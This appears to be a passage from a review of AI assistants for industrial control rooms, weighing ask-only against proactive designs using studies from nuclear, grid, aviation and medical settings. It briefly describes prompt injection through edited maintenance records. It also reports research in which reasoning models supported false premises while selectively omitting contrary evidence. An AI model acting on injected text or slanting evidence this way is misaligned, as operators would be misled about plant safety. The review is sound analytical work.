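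### Is the AI extra work?

After the last fault, people in the AI group rated how much extra work the AI had caused them. Abbas and colleagues found that those who gave higher ratings also tended to react faster, face fewer alarms and have lower skin conductance, even though all three usually go with a lower workload.

This has several possible explanations. Reading each suggestion carefully may have added work but helped people react sooner. People who were already quick may have found the AI a nuisance. The ratings were given at the end, so they could also reflect how well the session had gone. People who trusted the AI more reacted faster, but trust might have sped them up, or doing well might have led them to trust it.

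The links with additional workload could also be due to chance. The researchers looked for correlations stronger than 0.4. In a group of 25 people, about one in 20 pairs of unrelated measures will have a correlation that strong. The study had roughly 40 measures, which makes 780 pairs, so chance alone could produce nearly 40 such correlations. The researchers then applied a much stricter threshold, and the workload links are not among the results they discuss from that analysis.

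Other correlations partly resulted from how participants were scored. Within the AI group, people who acknowledged more suggestions had higher awareness scores, but two of the three awareness questions for this group were about the AI's suggestions, so anyone who had read them would score better. The correlation is therefore weak evidence against the idea that relying on the AI reduces awareness. The researchers also counted any departure from the AI's exact setting as error, so a participant who found a different but equally safe setting would have looked less accurate.

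Comparing the groups is a better way to tell whether the AI adds work, since the comparison doesn't depend on which participants chose to use it. Overall workload didn't differ significantly between the groups. Some people probably found the AI a burden while others found that it saved them effort, which an average wouldn't show.

Abbas and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict from the plant's logs which participants would fail. They report 95.8 per cent accuracy, but this is hard to interpret without knowing what share of participants failed. If failures were rare, a model that predicted success for everyone would also be accurate. The assistant in this trial didn't use such predictions, but they suggest that one could, offering to take over part of the work when an operator is struggling.

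### Nuclear plants: finding the right procedure

When something goes wrong in a nuclear plant, operators have to identify the matching abnormal operating procedure, the written instructions for that type of fault. Hsieh and colleagues (2012) tested a system that helps them find it by using a database of symptoms to filter out irrelevant information and put the critical alarms first. The participants were 32 graduate students with backgrounds similar to those of new operators, and they had to pass a qualification test before the experiment.

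According to Abbas and colleagues' summary of the study, the system cut errors and decision time by 25 per cent each and increased accuracy by 18 per cent. The students also had a lower mental workload and preferred working with the system. Hsieh and colleagues didn't measure situation awareness, so they couldn't have detected a loss like the one in the chemical plant.

These results are encouraging for assistants that wait to be asked, although the study compared support with no support. An operator who has to pick a procedure already knows that something is wrong, because the alarms have sounded. The operator still has to search a large set of documents under pressure, and a system can help with that on request.

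Kang and Lee (2022) designed a system that monitors a nuclear plant in the first minutes of an emergency, identifies risks and puts the most important tasks first. In scenario tests, it reduced the number of tasks by 95 per cent. Fewer tasks should leave fewer chances for mistakes, but a count of tasks doesn't measure how often people would make mistakes. Like the system Hsieh and colleagues tested, Kang and Lee's system follows fixed rules, so it is least dependable in situations its designers didn't foresee.

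### Trust in chatbots at nuclear plants

The US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory is studying assistants based on language models. One candidate is a chat window for VIPER, a program that combines sensor data, work orders and incident reports to diagnose the health of equipment. An operator could ask about the state of the plant in ordinary language instead of collecting readings by hand, but the chat window would not volunteer suggestions.

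*Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) reports a preliminary review of 41 papers but no trial results. At the time, the team was testing whether colour-coding a model's confidence in its answers changes how people behave, and was preparing to compare university students with the laboratory's employees.

The review uses a well-known model that divides trust in automation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload and task difficulty. Learned trust comes from what the person has heard about a system and then from using it. Operators can learn how reliable a system is only by using it, and the students in the chemical plant trial did so for about an hour, so their trust ratings may largely reflect what they already thought of AI.

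Yamani and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which an AI's performance and reliability predicted how much people trusted it. Its perceived personality, resemblance to a human and reputation also predicted trust. This is a problem for designers who want people's trust to match the AI's reliability, because a developer can improve all three without making its answers more accurate. People with more experience of AI tended to trust it more. Age made no significant difference, which matters to an industry with many older operators.

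When the stakes were high, people in some studies relied on automation more, sometimes more than on human colleagues, while in others they relied on it less. One study found that people became more accurate when the risk was greater but took longer to check the automation's answers, which is practical in a control room only if there is time. Yamani and colleagues note that researchers had not yet studied how the particular risks of nuclear operations affect trust in language models.

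They also describe what happens when a chatbot invents an answer. An operator who notices may trust the chatbot less, which is safer than missing the error and possibly drawing the wrong conclusion about the plant.

### Support against no support

None of these experiments isolates the effect of who starts the exchange. In the chemical plant experiment, the AI gave people an earlier warning, a diagnosis and an exact remedy in one box. An ask-only version could offer the same diagnosis and remedy, but operators would get the early warning only if they asked in time. An ask-only assistant would lose most of the benefit if the AI group was faster mainly because of the warning, but it might keep most of it if the group was faster because nobody had to search through procedures.

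Researchers could separate these effects in the same simulator by adding a group that has the same AI in a box that stays closed until the participant opens it. They would have to record when people opened the box and ask everyone the same awareness questions at the same times. They would need about 64 people in each group, more than twice as many as the AI group had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a moderate difference of half a standard deviation. Even then, the test would favour the ask-only design, because participants would expect a fault within minutes, much as the pilots in the rerouting experiment knew they had a decision to make.

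Experience could also change the result, but the trial's findings only hint at how, and they conflict. Abbas and colleagues noticed that people who knew the industry better tended to prefer the written procedures to the AI, while people who said they were more familiar with control rooms tended to rate the AI as more helpful. Licensed operators might gain less from a recommendation than students do, since they already know many of the procedures, but they should also be better at spotting a bad recommendation. The students had little chance to show whether they could spot one. Some of the AI's first suggestions didn't fix the fault, but the researchers never had it recommend something dangerous.

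## Does waiting to be asked limit the harm a faulty AI can do?

An ask-only design can also limit the harm from an AI that nobody fully trusts. A faulty assistant that has to wait can't interrupt the operator. When it does respond, the operator knows what question it is answering, so nonsense should be easier to spot. If it stops working, the operator still has the existing alarms, displays and procedures. An ask-only design protects well against an assistant that crashes or talks too much, but much less well against one that gives convincing wrong answers.

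### Fewer wrong answers, and fewer right ones

Suppose a control room has 1,000 disturbances, and its assistant diagnoses 95 per cent of them correctly. If it volunteers a diagnosis every time, operators receive 50 wrong ones and 950 right ones. If they have to ask, and do so in 300 cases, they receive 15 wrong ones and 285 right ones. This reduces both the harm and the help by 70 per cent. Switching off a proactive assistant for 70 per cent of the disturbances would have the same effect.

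Waiting would do better than that if operators mostly asked when the assistant was reliable, but people tend to ask when they feel unsure. They often feel unsure because a situation is unfamiliar, and the assistant's models may be weakest in unfamiliar situations. If it is wrong in 10 per cent of those 300 cases, operators receive 30 wrong diagnoses and 270 right ones, or about 11 wrong for every 100 right, compared with about five for the assistant that always speaks.

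An assistant that waits to be asked can also delay the operator by answering slowly. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes a system that the turbine maker GE Vernova runs at two gas power plants. It traces which conditions in the control software could have caused an alarm or shutdown. In an early version, the language model controlled the number of searches, which ranged from none to 31. The median answer took 14.2 seconds, and the slowest 5 per cent took more than 108 seconds. The engineers replaced this with eight fixed types of search, which cut the median to 4.8 seconds and the threshold for the slowest 5 per cent to 12.7 seconds.

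The ask-only design has a clearer advantage when the assistant crashes. The next person who asks a question gets no answer and knows that something is wrong, whereas a proactive assistant's crash can go unnoticed, as the crash of FirstEnergy's alarm software did in 2003. But a wrong answer doesn't alert the operator that the assistant is faulty. The company may also be tempted to retire a display that the assistant seems to have made redundant, which would leave operators with fewer other tools when the assistant fails.

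### Invented facts and missing information

A language model can invent a connection between two substations as fluently as it describes a real one. In *PS-HalluBench*, Chowdhury, Rahman and Li (2026) gave ten models 200 questions about power systems to answer without calculators or other tools. The models got 39 per cent right. They did worst at finding which parts of a network would exceed their operating limits, getting 22 per cent of those questions right. The best model, GPT-5.4, got 62.5 per cent of these right and typically took more than three minutes per question.

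The questions were deliberately hard, and several of the models were small, so these aren't error rates for a finished product. The results for the 21 questions that left out something essential are more worrying. The models correctly declined to answer these only 41 per cent of the time, whereas they were right 78 per cent of the time when a question contained enough information. An operator in a hurry may not realise that a question lacks a necessary detail, especially if the assistant answers it confidently.

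GPT-5.4 correctly answered 28 of 40 questions about how networks were connected, and 39 when it received verified connection data. In a separate test, it found the best places for small generators on a network in 20 per cent of cases alone and 70 per cent with five rounds of feedback from a power-flow program. With feedback, the median case took over seven minutes. A rule of thumb combined with the same program found the best places 55 per cent of the time in a fraction of a second, although its choices were further from the best on average.

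Many nuclear plants can't send their data to an outside company, so they need a model that runs on their own computers. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, tested one that fits on a single workstation. They gave it 14 past papers from the fundamentals exam for US reactor operators, which has a pass mark of 80 per cent. The model answered 52 per cent of the questions correctly and passed no paper. After further training on 3,577 worked answers, and with reference handbooks to search, it passed eight. The exam doesn't cover emergency procedures or the details of a particular plant, so even a model that passed every paper could be wrong about a valve in the operator's own plant.

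Searching documents creates another risk, because a language model receives the operator's question and the retrieved text together and can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction. Someone able to edit a maintenance record might therefore change the assistant's answers without modifying the assistant. Waiting to be asked doesn't prevent this, because the operator's question triggers the search that retrieves the text. Atomic Canyon's NIVA cites its source records, which helps users catch invented facts, but a cited record may itself be false or out of date.

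### Agreeing with the question

Knowing the question helps an operator judge the answer only if the question is sound. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims into questions that ranged from neutral enquiries to demands for a report supporting the claim. They tested models that work through a problem before answering and found that these failed to challenge 26 to 42 per cent of the false claims, depending on the model. When the user demanded supporting evidence, the range rose to 37 to 70 per cent.

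They also examined 240 responses in which two of the models had supported a false claim. In 57 per cent of these, the model's working, which users often don't read, expressed doubt. In 43 per cent, the working showed the model choosing supportive facts, leaving out contrary ones or misrepresenting the evidence. An operator could check every statement in such an answer without finding what the model had left out.

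Newer models may be better at this. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 35 of 40 power-system questions from Chowdhury and colleagues, most of which contained a false premise. But the reader also has to notice the correction. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports how seven models responded when users made a false statement while asking for study materials or academic papers. About 65 per cent of the responses contained some disagreement, often hedged or mixed with praise. Self-described professors were less likely than students to get a plain correction, so licensed operators who mention their experience may also be less likely to get one.

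In the same research, 300 people rated how accurate false statements were before and after reading a model's response. Among English and German speakers, only plain corrections reliably changed their beliefs. English speakers rated the statements inaccurate 29 per cent of the time after reading hedged corrections. Plain corrections raised this only to 47 per cent, perhaps because responses to such requests averaged 47 lines, with two or three spent on the disagreement. Chinese speakers showed a different pattern, so the results don't support one style of correction for everyone. The participants were also reading about unfamiliar exam topics, whereas operators know their plant.

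### When the sensor is right and the question is wrong

Suppose a flow sensor in a cooling loop suddenly shows half the normal flow. The operator has seen sensors like this fail before and asks the assistant how to confirm that this one has failed. It sensibly suggests inspecting the wiring, testing the power supply and looking up the last calibration. The calibration turns out to be overdue, and the operator concludes that the sensor is faulty. In fact, a clogging filter has halved the flow.

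Every step in the answer was correct, but the operator could not have learned much about the flow from any of them. If the machine gives off heat at a constant rate, halving the flow doubles the temperature rise of the water passing through it. A rise of 20 degrees instead of the usual 10 would be strong evidence that the sensor was right.

The assistant helped the operator check whether the sensor's calibration was overdue, but never mentioned the doubled temperature rise, which is much stronger evidence. Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose the chance of a sensor fault is 50 per cent at first, and that 30 per cent of failed sensors are overdue for calibration, compared with 20 per cent of working ones. Finding that the calibration is overdue raises the chance of a fault to 60 per cent. Suppose also that the doubled temperature rise appears in 90 per cent of cases of real low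 flow, but in only 5 per cent of sensor faults. Finding it then cuts the chance of a sensor fault from 60 per cent to about 8 per cent.

The operator could have asked what might explain the low reading and which other readings would distinguish the explanations. An assistant with live data might also have noticed the temperature without being asked. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes giving GPT-4o 31 live measurements from a test facility. The model correctly attributed a power output of zero to fully inserted control rods rather than broken equipment. However, the rod position was among the measurements and the test was a routine start-up, so this diagnosis was probably easier than correcting someone who already blames the sensor.

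A proactive assistant could have pointed out the temperature before the operator formed a theory. But it could also have reported a sensor fault that didn't exist. The wrong premise would then have come from the assistant, and the operator might have asked it to help confirm the fault.

### Choosing what the operator looks at

A proactive assistant can mislead an operator without saying anything false. If three problems are developing on a grid and it warns about two, the operator may spend the next ten minutes on those while the third gets worse. An assistant that waits to be asked doesn't have this influence when the operator asks about a particular line, but it does when someone asks what needs attention most.

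Alarm filters have a similar effect. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, written for the Halden nuclear research project in Norway, Bye (2026) notes that operators often recognise the state of a plant from the pattern of its alarms. If an AI filtered out 60 of 80 alarms during a disturbance, the remaining 20 could resemble a different fault. Bye suggests that such a system could supplement the operators' own analysis of the alarms. To do that analysis, operators need to see the full list.

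The AI's silence is hard to interpret for the same reason. It might mean that the plant is healthy, that the AI has judged a problem unimportant, or that there is a problem nobody designed it to detect. A light showing that the program is running rules out a crash, but it doesn't rule out any of these three explanations.

### Permission to speak and permission to act

Write access, meaning permission to change settings or send commands, affects how an AI's errors reach the plant far more than permission to volunteer suggestions does.

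| | The assistant can only read data | The assistant can also operate equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Ask-only | It gives a wrong answer, which does harm if someone acts on it | It misunderstands a request and opens the wrong valve |
| Proactive | It sends a wrong recommendation, which does harm if someone acts on it | It acts on a false diagnosis before anyone has asked about the problem |

An ask-only assistant with write access can do harm that a proactive assistant without write access can't. Even a well-meant request may be ambiguous. In one turbine controller that Fu and Gabriel studied, the same name refers to different pieces of control logic in more than 150 places. An assistant asked to change a setting there could guess which one the operator meant and change the wrong one.

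GE Vernova's assistant can't make that change, because it has read-only access to the plant's alarms and historical data. When a name is ambiguous, it lists the possibilities and asks which one the user means. It declines requests outside its eight types of search. The language model explains the results but can't alter the diagram of retrieved evidence, so the user can check the explanation against the diagram. The system also records when a search has reached its size limit. Without that record, a shortened list of causes could look complete.

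These precautions limit some errors, but there is little evidence on how well they protect a plant. Another language model judged the assistant's answers to 40 computer-generated questions and scored them 94 per cent for correctness. Site rules prevent usage data from leaving the plants, and Fu and Gabriel report no measurements of whether operators respond faster or make fewer mistakes with the assistant.

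Write access can also be less obvious than a command to a valve. An assistant that can close a work order or edit a procedure changes what the next person reads, even though it doesn't move any equipment. Bye warns that maintenance systems can introduce hidden faults that affect the plant later. A tool for searching past events also needs stricter treatment once it starts giving live advice to the control room, even if its software hasn't changed.

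### Relying on conventional protection

A plant doesn't necessarily have to prove that its AI is safe. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, argue that engineers can use a capable but unproven AI if conventional equipment prevents its mistakes from causing an accident. Reactor shutdown systems and railway signals that switch to "stop" after a failure already work on this principle. Their preferred arrangement for an AI that controls a process has three layers:

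1. The AI runs the process in normal conditions.
2. A monitor watches the state of the plant and returns control to the old controller if the AI performs badly.
3. An independent safety system shuts the plant down if it reaches a dangerous limit.

The engineers then have to show that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with the safety system, but not that the AI is always right. If the AI makes a mistake, the likely result is an unnecessary shutdown, which is expensive but safe.

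This avoids a standard of proof that a language model probably couldn't meet. Bye writes that AI engineers may be satisfied with 94 per cent correct answers, whereas nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. Testing alone can't show that a system meets that standard, because engineers would need about three million realistic tests without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in a million uses.

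Bye applies the same reasoning to nuclear plants, where the safety claim could rest on the traditional systems rather than the AI. This fits the official advice against leaving safety decisions to language models. A plant can take this approach whether its assistant waits to be asked or volunteers suggestions.

Winther and Fredriksen, however, leave human-AI interaction out of their analysis, and an advisory assistant affects the plant only through a human. In the cooling-loop example, the flow sensor might also feed the shutdown system. If the AI's advice leads the operator to believe the sensor has failed, the operator might take it out of service, which would weaken the shutdown system. The engineers' argument for independence would still look sound, because no cable or software connects the AI to that system. Plants use several sensors and restrict who may bypass them, which should stop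 one mistake from disabling the whole system. Those safeguards are weaker if the operator applies the same wrong explanation to every sensor that agrees with the first.

Protection also acts only on the dangers it can measure. If an operator follows bad advice and closes a switch while a crew is working behind it, a relay may cut the power within a fraction of a second, but someone could already be hurt. In the example of the two transmission lines, a relay that correctly disconnects the overloaded second line still leaves the city without power.

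Bad advice can also make the plant need its protection system more often. Suppose the system fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed. If the plant needs it once a year, it should fail about once in 10,000 years on average. If bad advice causes two more emergencies a year, the same system should fail about once in 3,300 years.

Operators who check the advice can prevent some of those emergencies. Bye's "wild idea" for keeping them alert is to have a language model mix good and bad advice at random. This might stop operators from accepting answers out of habit, but in a working plant it would introduce a new hazard, because they could miss some of the bad advice.

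## What designs lie between silence and unrequested advice?

Several designs fall between an assistant that stays silent and one that volunteers a complete plan. The assistant can announce a problem without suggesting a remedy, comment only on what the operator has already decided, or offer more help when the operator is busy. Most of these designs come from medicine and aviation, and few have been tested in a control room.

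The table applies these designs to the two transmission lines. One line has tripped, the other will exceed its limit in 20 minutes, and closing a switch would relieve it.

| Design | What starts the exchange | What reaches the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, with advice on request | The forecast of an overload | A warning about the second line at minute 0, and the switching action only if the operator asks |
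| Critiquing | A switching order that the operator has begun | A warning that this order would overload a transformer |
| Evidence for and against | An idea that the operator puts to the assistant | Facts that support the idea and facts that count against it |
| Continuous support | Nothing, because the display is always on | The weak points of the network, before and after the line trips |
| Interval prompts | The clock | An invitation every few minutes to look at the latest plan |
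| Adaptive support | Heavy demand, a tired operator or poor decisions | More help than usual |

### Announcing the problem and holding back the remedy

With this design, the operator doesn't need to suspect a problem, which FirstEnergy's operators failed to do in 2003. The operator also has a chance to think of a remedy before seeing the assistant's, but can skip this step because the plan is available as soon as the alert appears. The design doesn't reduce missed events, since the assistant can't announce an overload it doesn't forecast.

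*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that gives even less advice. It directs pathologists to parts of a tissue image that may contain a tumour, without showing how it classified them or how confident it was. Its designers set the threshold to miss as few tumours as possible rather than to maximise accuracy. A pathologist who finds nothing in the suggested areas can therefore be fairly sure that the rest of the image is clear.

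A low threshold for flagging suits pathologists because they are examining the image anyway, so they can check a false lead with a brief look. On the grid, though, a false alert can interrupt a switching operation. As a compromise, a grid assistant could silently mark possible overloads on the network map and sound an alert only for likely ones.

Air traffic researchers have run a trial that should show how much a recommendation adds to an alert. According to Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants*, eight controllers, each with more than ten years' experience, kept aircraft apart in three conditions. In one, software only detected conflicts. In the other two, it also proposed a solution, either from an AI trained on real controllers' decisions or from a method based on expert judgement. SESAR, the European air traffic research programme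 behind the trial, said it was too early to give results. No condition held the solution back until the controller asked, so the trial can't show whether waiting would be better than displaying it at once.

### Commenting on a plan the operator has begun

Critiquing makes the operator think first, because the assistant can't comment until the operator has a plan. The best-known test involved blood-bank technologists, who must identify a patient's antibodies before a transfusion. They mix the patient's serum with red cells from several donors and use the pattern of reactions to rule out antibodies one by one. A wrong answer can lead to a dangerous transfusion.

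*Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1999) describes an experiment in which technologists identified antibodies using a program that displayed the test results and let them mark each antibody as ruled out or still possible. For some technologists, the program pointed out when they ruled out an antibody without good grounds or reached a conclusion that didn't fit the data. Others used the same program with the critiques turned off. Those who received critiques made far fewer wrong identifications. They also did better on a case that the program's knowledge didn't fully cover, which is encouraging because a computer that solves the whole problem is most dangerous in such cases.

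The program could do this because technologists normally work through the problem in small steps, and the screen recorded each one. It caught a mistake while the person still remembered the reason for that step. A grid operator does much of this work mentally or on the telephone, so the assistant may not detect a plan until the operator begins preparing a switching order. If the operator takes six minutes to reach that point and the order would overload a transformer, only 14 minutes remain to find an alternative. Commenting on earlier steps would save time but interrupt the operator more often.

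Critiquing also doesn't help an operator who hasn't noticed the problem. The technologists knew they had to identify the antibodies in a sample. But an operator who believes the second line is healthy prepares no switching order, so the assistant has nothing to critique and the overload occurs at minute 20. Critiquing works better as an addition to alerts than as a replacement for them. A mistaken critique can also persuade the operator to drop a sound plan.

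Cognitive forcing is a cruder way to make people think first. It hides a recommendation until they have made an initial decision, or makes them wait before it appears. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which such methods made people rely on AI more appropriately, but users disliked them and had no help while they were thinking. A two-minute wait might be acceptable when an overload is 20 minutes away, but it would be reckless when the overload is three minutes away.

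### Evidence for and against the operator's idea

One psychological objection to recommendations is that an operator who receives a finished plan has to work backwards from it to the evidence, and may stop as soon as the plan looks reasonable. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that giving people recommendations doesn't match how they make decisions and takes control away from them. He proposes "evaluative AI", in which the person chooses which possibilities to consider and the system supplies evidence for and against each.

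On the grid, the operator might ask about closing the switch. The assistant would show that closing it lowers the load on the second line to 75 per cent but leaves the network with no spare route if the third line fails. It wouldn't rank this plan against others or tell the operator to go ahead.

This design is meant to prevent the failure in the cooling-loop example, where an operator wrongly blamed a flow sensor and the assistant helped look for signs of a fault in it. An assistant that always has to supply contrary evidence would have reported the doubled temperature rise along with the overdue calibration, without the operator having to think of asking for it.

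A list of points for and against can still mislead if it doesn't show how much each point matters. With the invented figures in that example, the overdue calibration multiplies the odds of a sensor fault by 1.5, while the temperature rise divides them by 18. An operator who saw one point on each side might think the evidence was balanced. If the assistant also gave the weights, the operator could work out the answer from them, and the display would amount to a recommendation.

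The operator also has to think of the right possibility. If the real cause is a clogged filter and the operator asks only about the sensor and the pump, the assistant may give excellent evidence about both without helping to find the cause. A proposed redesign of a hospital tool for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, offers a partial solution. The existing tool gives doctors a risk score and alerts them when it is high. The redesign, described by Zhang and colleagues, would suggest the laboratory tests most likely to reduce uncertainty about how the patient's condition will develop. A plant assistant could similarly suggest the next reading to check, which may point to a cause the operator hadn't considered.

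Miller's paper argues for this kind of support but doesn't test it experimentally. GridOptions already gives evidence for and against several plans, but TenneT's operators can't submit their own, and letting them do so is the central part of Miller's proposal.

### Support that starts before the emergency

Zhang and colleagues tested another way to help people reason forwards, from the situation to a decision. They tested it on diversions, in which a flight can't reach its destination and the pilots have to choose another airport. Pilots normally prepare for this during quiet stretches by keeping a backup plan in mind. A system that appears only in an emergency doesn't help with that preparation.

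The researchers had 32 professional pilots make a series of diversion decisions, after checking the scenarios with four others. All four versions of the program had a map and a table of nearby airports with their runways, weather and the fuel that would remain on arrival:

- The baseline version had no AI.
- The recommending version appeared once the pilot had entered the type of emergency. It sorted the airports and marked up to three as suitable. Yellow and red cells showed which requirements an airport barely met or failed, and pilots could change the requirements.
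- The continuous version was on from the start of the flight. It highlighted possible drawbacks, such as a wet runway, and adjusted the highlights when an emergency occurred, but never recommended an airport.
- The combined version gave continuous support in normal flight and added recommendations in an emergency.

Zhang and colleagues expected continuous support to reduce overreliance on the AI but slow decisions. They hoped that combining it with recommendations would allow fast decisions and also reduce overreliance. They found that continuous support helped pilots think beyond what the system covered, and that pilots accepted it better than recommendations. Pilots decided faster when they had both kinds of support. The researchers don't list reduced overreliance among their main findings. They also report that pilots' forward reasoning could be disrupted even with continuous support.

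These results suggest that a recommendation may influence people's thinking less if they already know the situation when it appears. In the older rerouting experiment, the computer showed its route before pilots had looked at the weather. With the combined version, pilots looked at the surrounding airports for some time before they saw a recommendation.

A grid version could continuously show which line would come closest to its limit if any other line failed, and which switches were out of service for repairs. The operator would then know before the first line tripped that the second was the weak point. The assistant would neither interrupt nor depend on a well-phrased question. But the operator has to look at the display, and may stop noticing a screen that shows minor weaknesses all day. The program for pilots could build on their habit of looking for alternate airports. A control room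 would need a similar habit, such as reviewing the weakest line at every handover.

### Prompts by the clock

An assistant can also offer its advice at fixed times. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) tested this in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*. Each participant supervised several simulated unmanned vehicles while a computer worked out which vehicle should do which task. The computer regularly prompted the participant to consider a new schedule, at one of three rates. Participants could also ask for a new schedule between prompts.

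Rapid replanning raised the operators' workload and made the vehicles less effective as a group. Operators who ignored the prompts and replanned when they chose tended to do worse than those who followed the computer's timing. This suggests that operators don't always know best when to consult an assistant. However, the operators chose how to respond to the prompts, so some may have replanned more because they were already doing badly.

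Prompts suited the vehicle task because the situation kept changing and a somewhat better schedule was usually available. A power grid can run for hours without needing a new plan. Prompts every ten minutes would interrupt operators 72 times in a 12-hour shift, nearly always with nothing to report, and would alone reach the highest message rate acceptable under the American alarm standard. If prompts came every 30 minutes and a line could trip at any time, there would be a one-in-three chance of the second line reaching its limit before the next prompt.

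Fixed prompts have one safety advantage over alerts. An operator who expects a message on the hour will notice if it doesn't come, and so won't mistake a crashed assistant for one with nothing to report. A brief hourly report that the forecast is running and has found no overload would give this benefit with few interruptions, as long as the assistant could still send alerts in between.

### Using the operator's decisions as the trigger

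Adaptive support gives more help when the operator seems to need it, so its designer has to decide what counts as a sign of need. In *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022) used the quality of the operator's decisions. Their system, tested at Delft University of Technology in a simplified air traffic control task, monitored "self-complicating" decisions, which are instructions that make the controller's later work harder. Once these passed a threshold, the system began suggesting ways to resolve conflicts between aircraft.

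Traffic was safer and more efficient when controllers had adaptive help with decisions than when they worked without it. But people who received more support were more frustrated and less willing to accept it, and they didn't rate their workload as lower. IJtsma and colleagues concluded that this kind of help is problematic unless the system can better infer what the person is trying to do. They thought it might be more fruitful to help people combine information and leave all decisions to them.

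In the grid example, an operator might move extra load onto a healthy line for five minutes so that a crew can safely leave a substation. An assistant that doesn't know the operator's intention could, by its own measure, judge this a bad decision that makes the overload harder to manage. If it then proposes switching actions, the operator has to deal with advice based on a misunderstanding. The advice also implies criticism, because the assistant offers it only after judging the operator's work to be poor.

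The comparison with unaided work doesn't show how much the trigger contributed. Controllers might have gained as much if the same proposals had appeared at every conflict or only on request. This trigger also reacts late, because the operator has to make several poor decisions before help arrives. An operator who makes no decisions, like FirstEnergy's operators for most of the afternoon, might never set it off.

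### How CODA decides when to help

CODA, the European air traffic assistant that Veyrié and colleagues describe, responds to the situation and the controller's condition instead. An earlier paper from the project, by Marsman, Lingam and colleagues, in *Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA)*, had drawn up fourteen strategies for adapting the help, based on published research and interviews with experts. The later design has three modes:

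| Mode | What CODA does | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Monitors and informs | Decides who handles every task |
| Proactive-Light | Recommends taking over a task | Approves or refuses |
| Proactive-Strong | Starts taking over a task and notifies the controller | Can veto the change, or reclaim the task before CODA carries it out |

CODA still volunteers information in Manual mode, so the mode isn't ask-only despite its name. Proactive-Strong goes beyond advice, because the task passes to CODA unless the controller objects. In the prototype, this means the task moves to CODA's side of the screen. CODA has no authority to give pilots instructions that keep aircraft apart.

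Three measures determine the mode. One is the amount and complexity of traffic, another is the load of routine tasks, and the third is the controller's need for support, which sensors estimate from signs of stress, fatigue and similar states. CODA rates each as low, medium or high, both now and a short time ahead, and chooses a mode as follows:

1. It converts the ratings to 1, 2 or 3 and takes a weighted average of the present and predicted values of each measure.
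2. It takes the highest of the three averages as the overall need for help.
3. If that figure stays above a threshold for a set time, CODA moves up one mode. A higher threshold applies to Proactive-Strong.
4. It moves down only when the figure has stayed below a separate, lower threshold for a set time. This keeps it from switching back and forth when demand hovers around one value.

Suppose traffic is medium now and likely to be high soon. If both values have equal weight, traffic scores 2.5. If routine tasks score 1.5 and the controller's need for support scores 1, the overall figure is 2.5. This falls between illustrative thresholds of 2 for Proactive-Light and 2.8 for Proactive-Strong, so CODA would begin to recommend taking over tasks.

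Because the formula takes the highest score, a tired controller with hardly any traffic could trigger Proactive-Strong by scoring 3 on need for support alone. Elsewhere in the paper, Veyrié and colleagues describe the controller's state as grounds for more help only when traffic or task load is also high, but the formula doesn't enforce this.

CODA can't enter Proactive-Strong without a reliable reading of the controller's state. If a sensor fails during a traffic peak, CODA drops to Proactive-Light or, depending on its settings, to Manual. This is cautious, but it returns work to the controller when traffic is heaviest.

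The three measures each have a present and a predicted value, and these can combine in 729 ways, too many for anyone to learn or review. Veyrié and colleagues therefore also built a decision tree that reduces the combinations to short rules of at most four conditions. The rule that applies can also serve as the explanation on the screen, for instance that CODA is offering more help because it predicts heavy traffic. To check whether such rules seemed sensible, the team collected 215 judgements from project partners, students and controllers about when the help should increase, decrease or stay the same.

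### What CODA may not touch

CODA handles only non-critical tasks, such as reminding the controller to pass on routine weather information or preparing to hand a flight over to the next sector. Whether a task is critical can depend on its purpose. CODA may suggest a change of speed to smooth the flow of traffic, but the controller handles the same change if its purpose is to keep two aircraft apart. CODA also leaves detecting conflicts to the controller and other equipment, and excludes any flight that may be in a conflict.

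A grid assistant with the same limits could record the outage in the log, draft the notice to the neighbouring control room and remind the operator to call the field crew. It could not warn that the second line was heading for an overload or recommend closing the switch. It would free some of the operator's attention, but that helps only if the operator uses it to check the second line. CODA offers good ideas for managing workload, but it doesn't settle whether an assistant should volunteer a safety warning.

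### What controllers asked for

Veyrié and colleagues held three workshops between November 2023 and October 2024. The participants included eight controllers with more than 15 years' experience, all instructors at the French civil aviation school ENAC, along with three student controllers and two engineering students. They wanted help with routine work, on certain conditions:

- The prototype gave them five seconds to veto a change. One comment was that "10 is better, 15 even better", and they wanted to be able to take a task back until CODA had started it.
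- They wanted about five or six minutes' notice of a change of mode, because that is how far ahead they plan.
- They complained that they couldn't see what CODA was doing. They asked for it to work with the radar screen and to put a symbol beside anything it had changed.
- They didn't want a running commentary on their mental state. The single word "FATIGUE" would do, with details available on request. They also suggested an alert to the supervisor when a controller was overloaded or tired.
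- They wanted training and a demonstration in heavy traffic, and didn't want to lose time checking CODA's work. They recommended moderate use so that controllers would keep their skills.

Many of these requests mix the two designs. The controllers wanted CODA to volunteer short notices about changes that affected their work and to give longer explanations only when asked. Veyrié and colleagues found that nobody wanted more frequent or richer explanations.

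The figures for the veto and the notice period came from the last workshop, which only two controllers attended. The controllers also taught at the institution that hosted the workshops and, as Veyrié and colleagues acknowledge, may have been unusually open to advanced automation. Their requests are a sensible starting point for a design, but people don't always perform best with the features they ask for.

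### CODA's trial with four controllers

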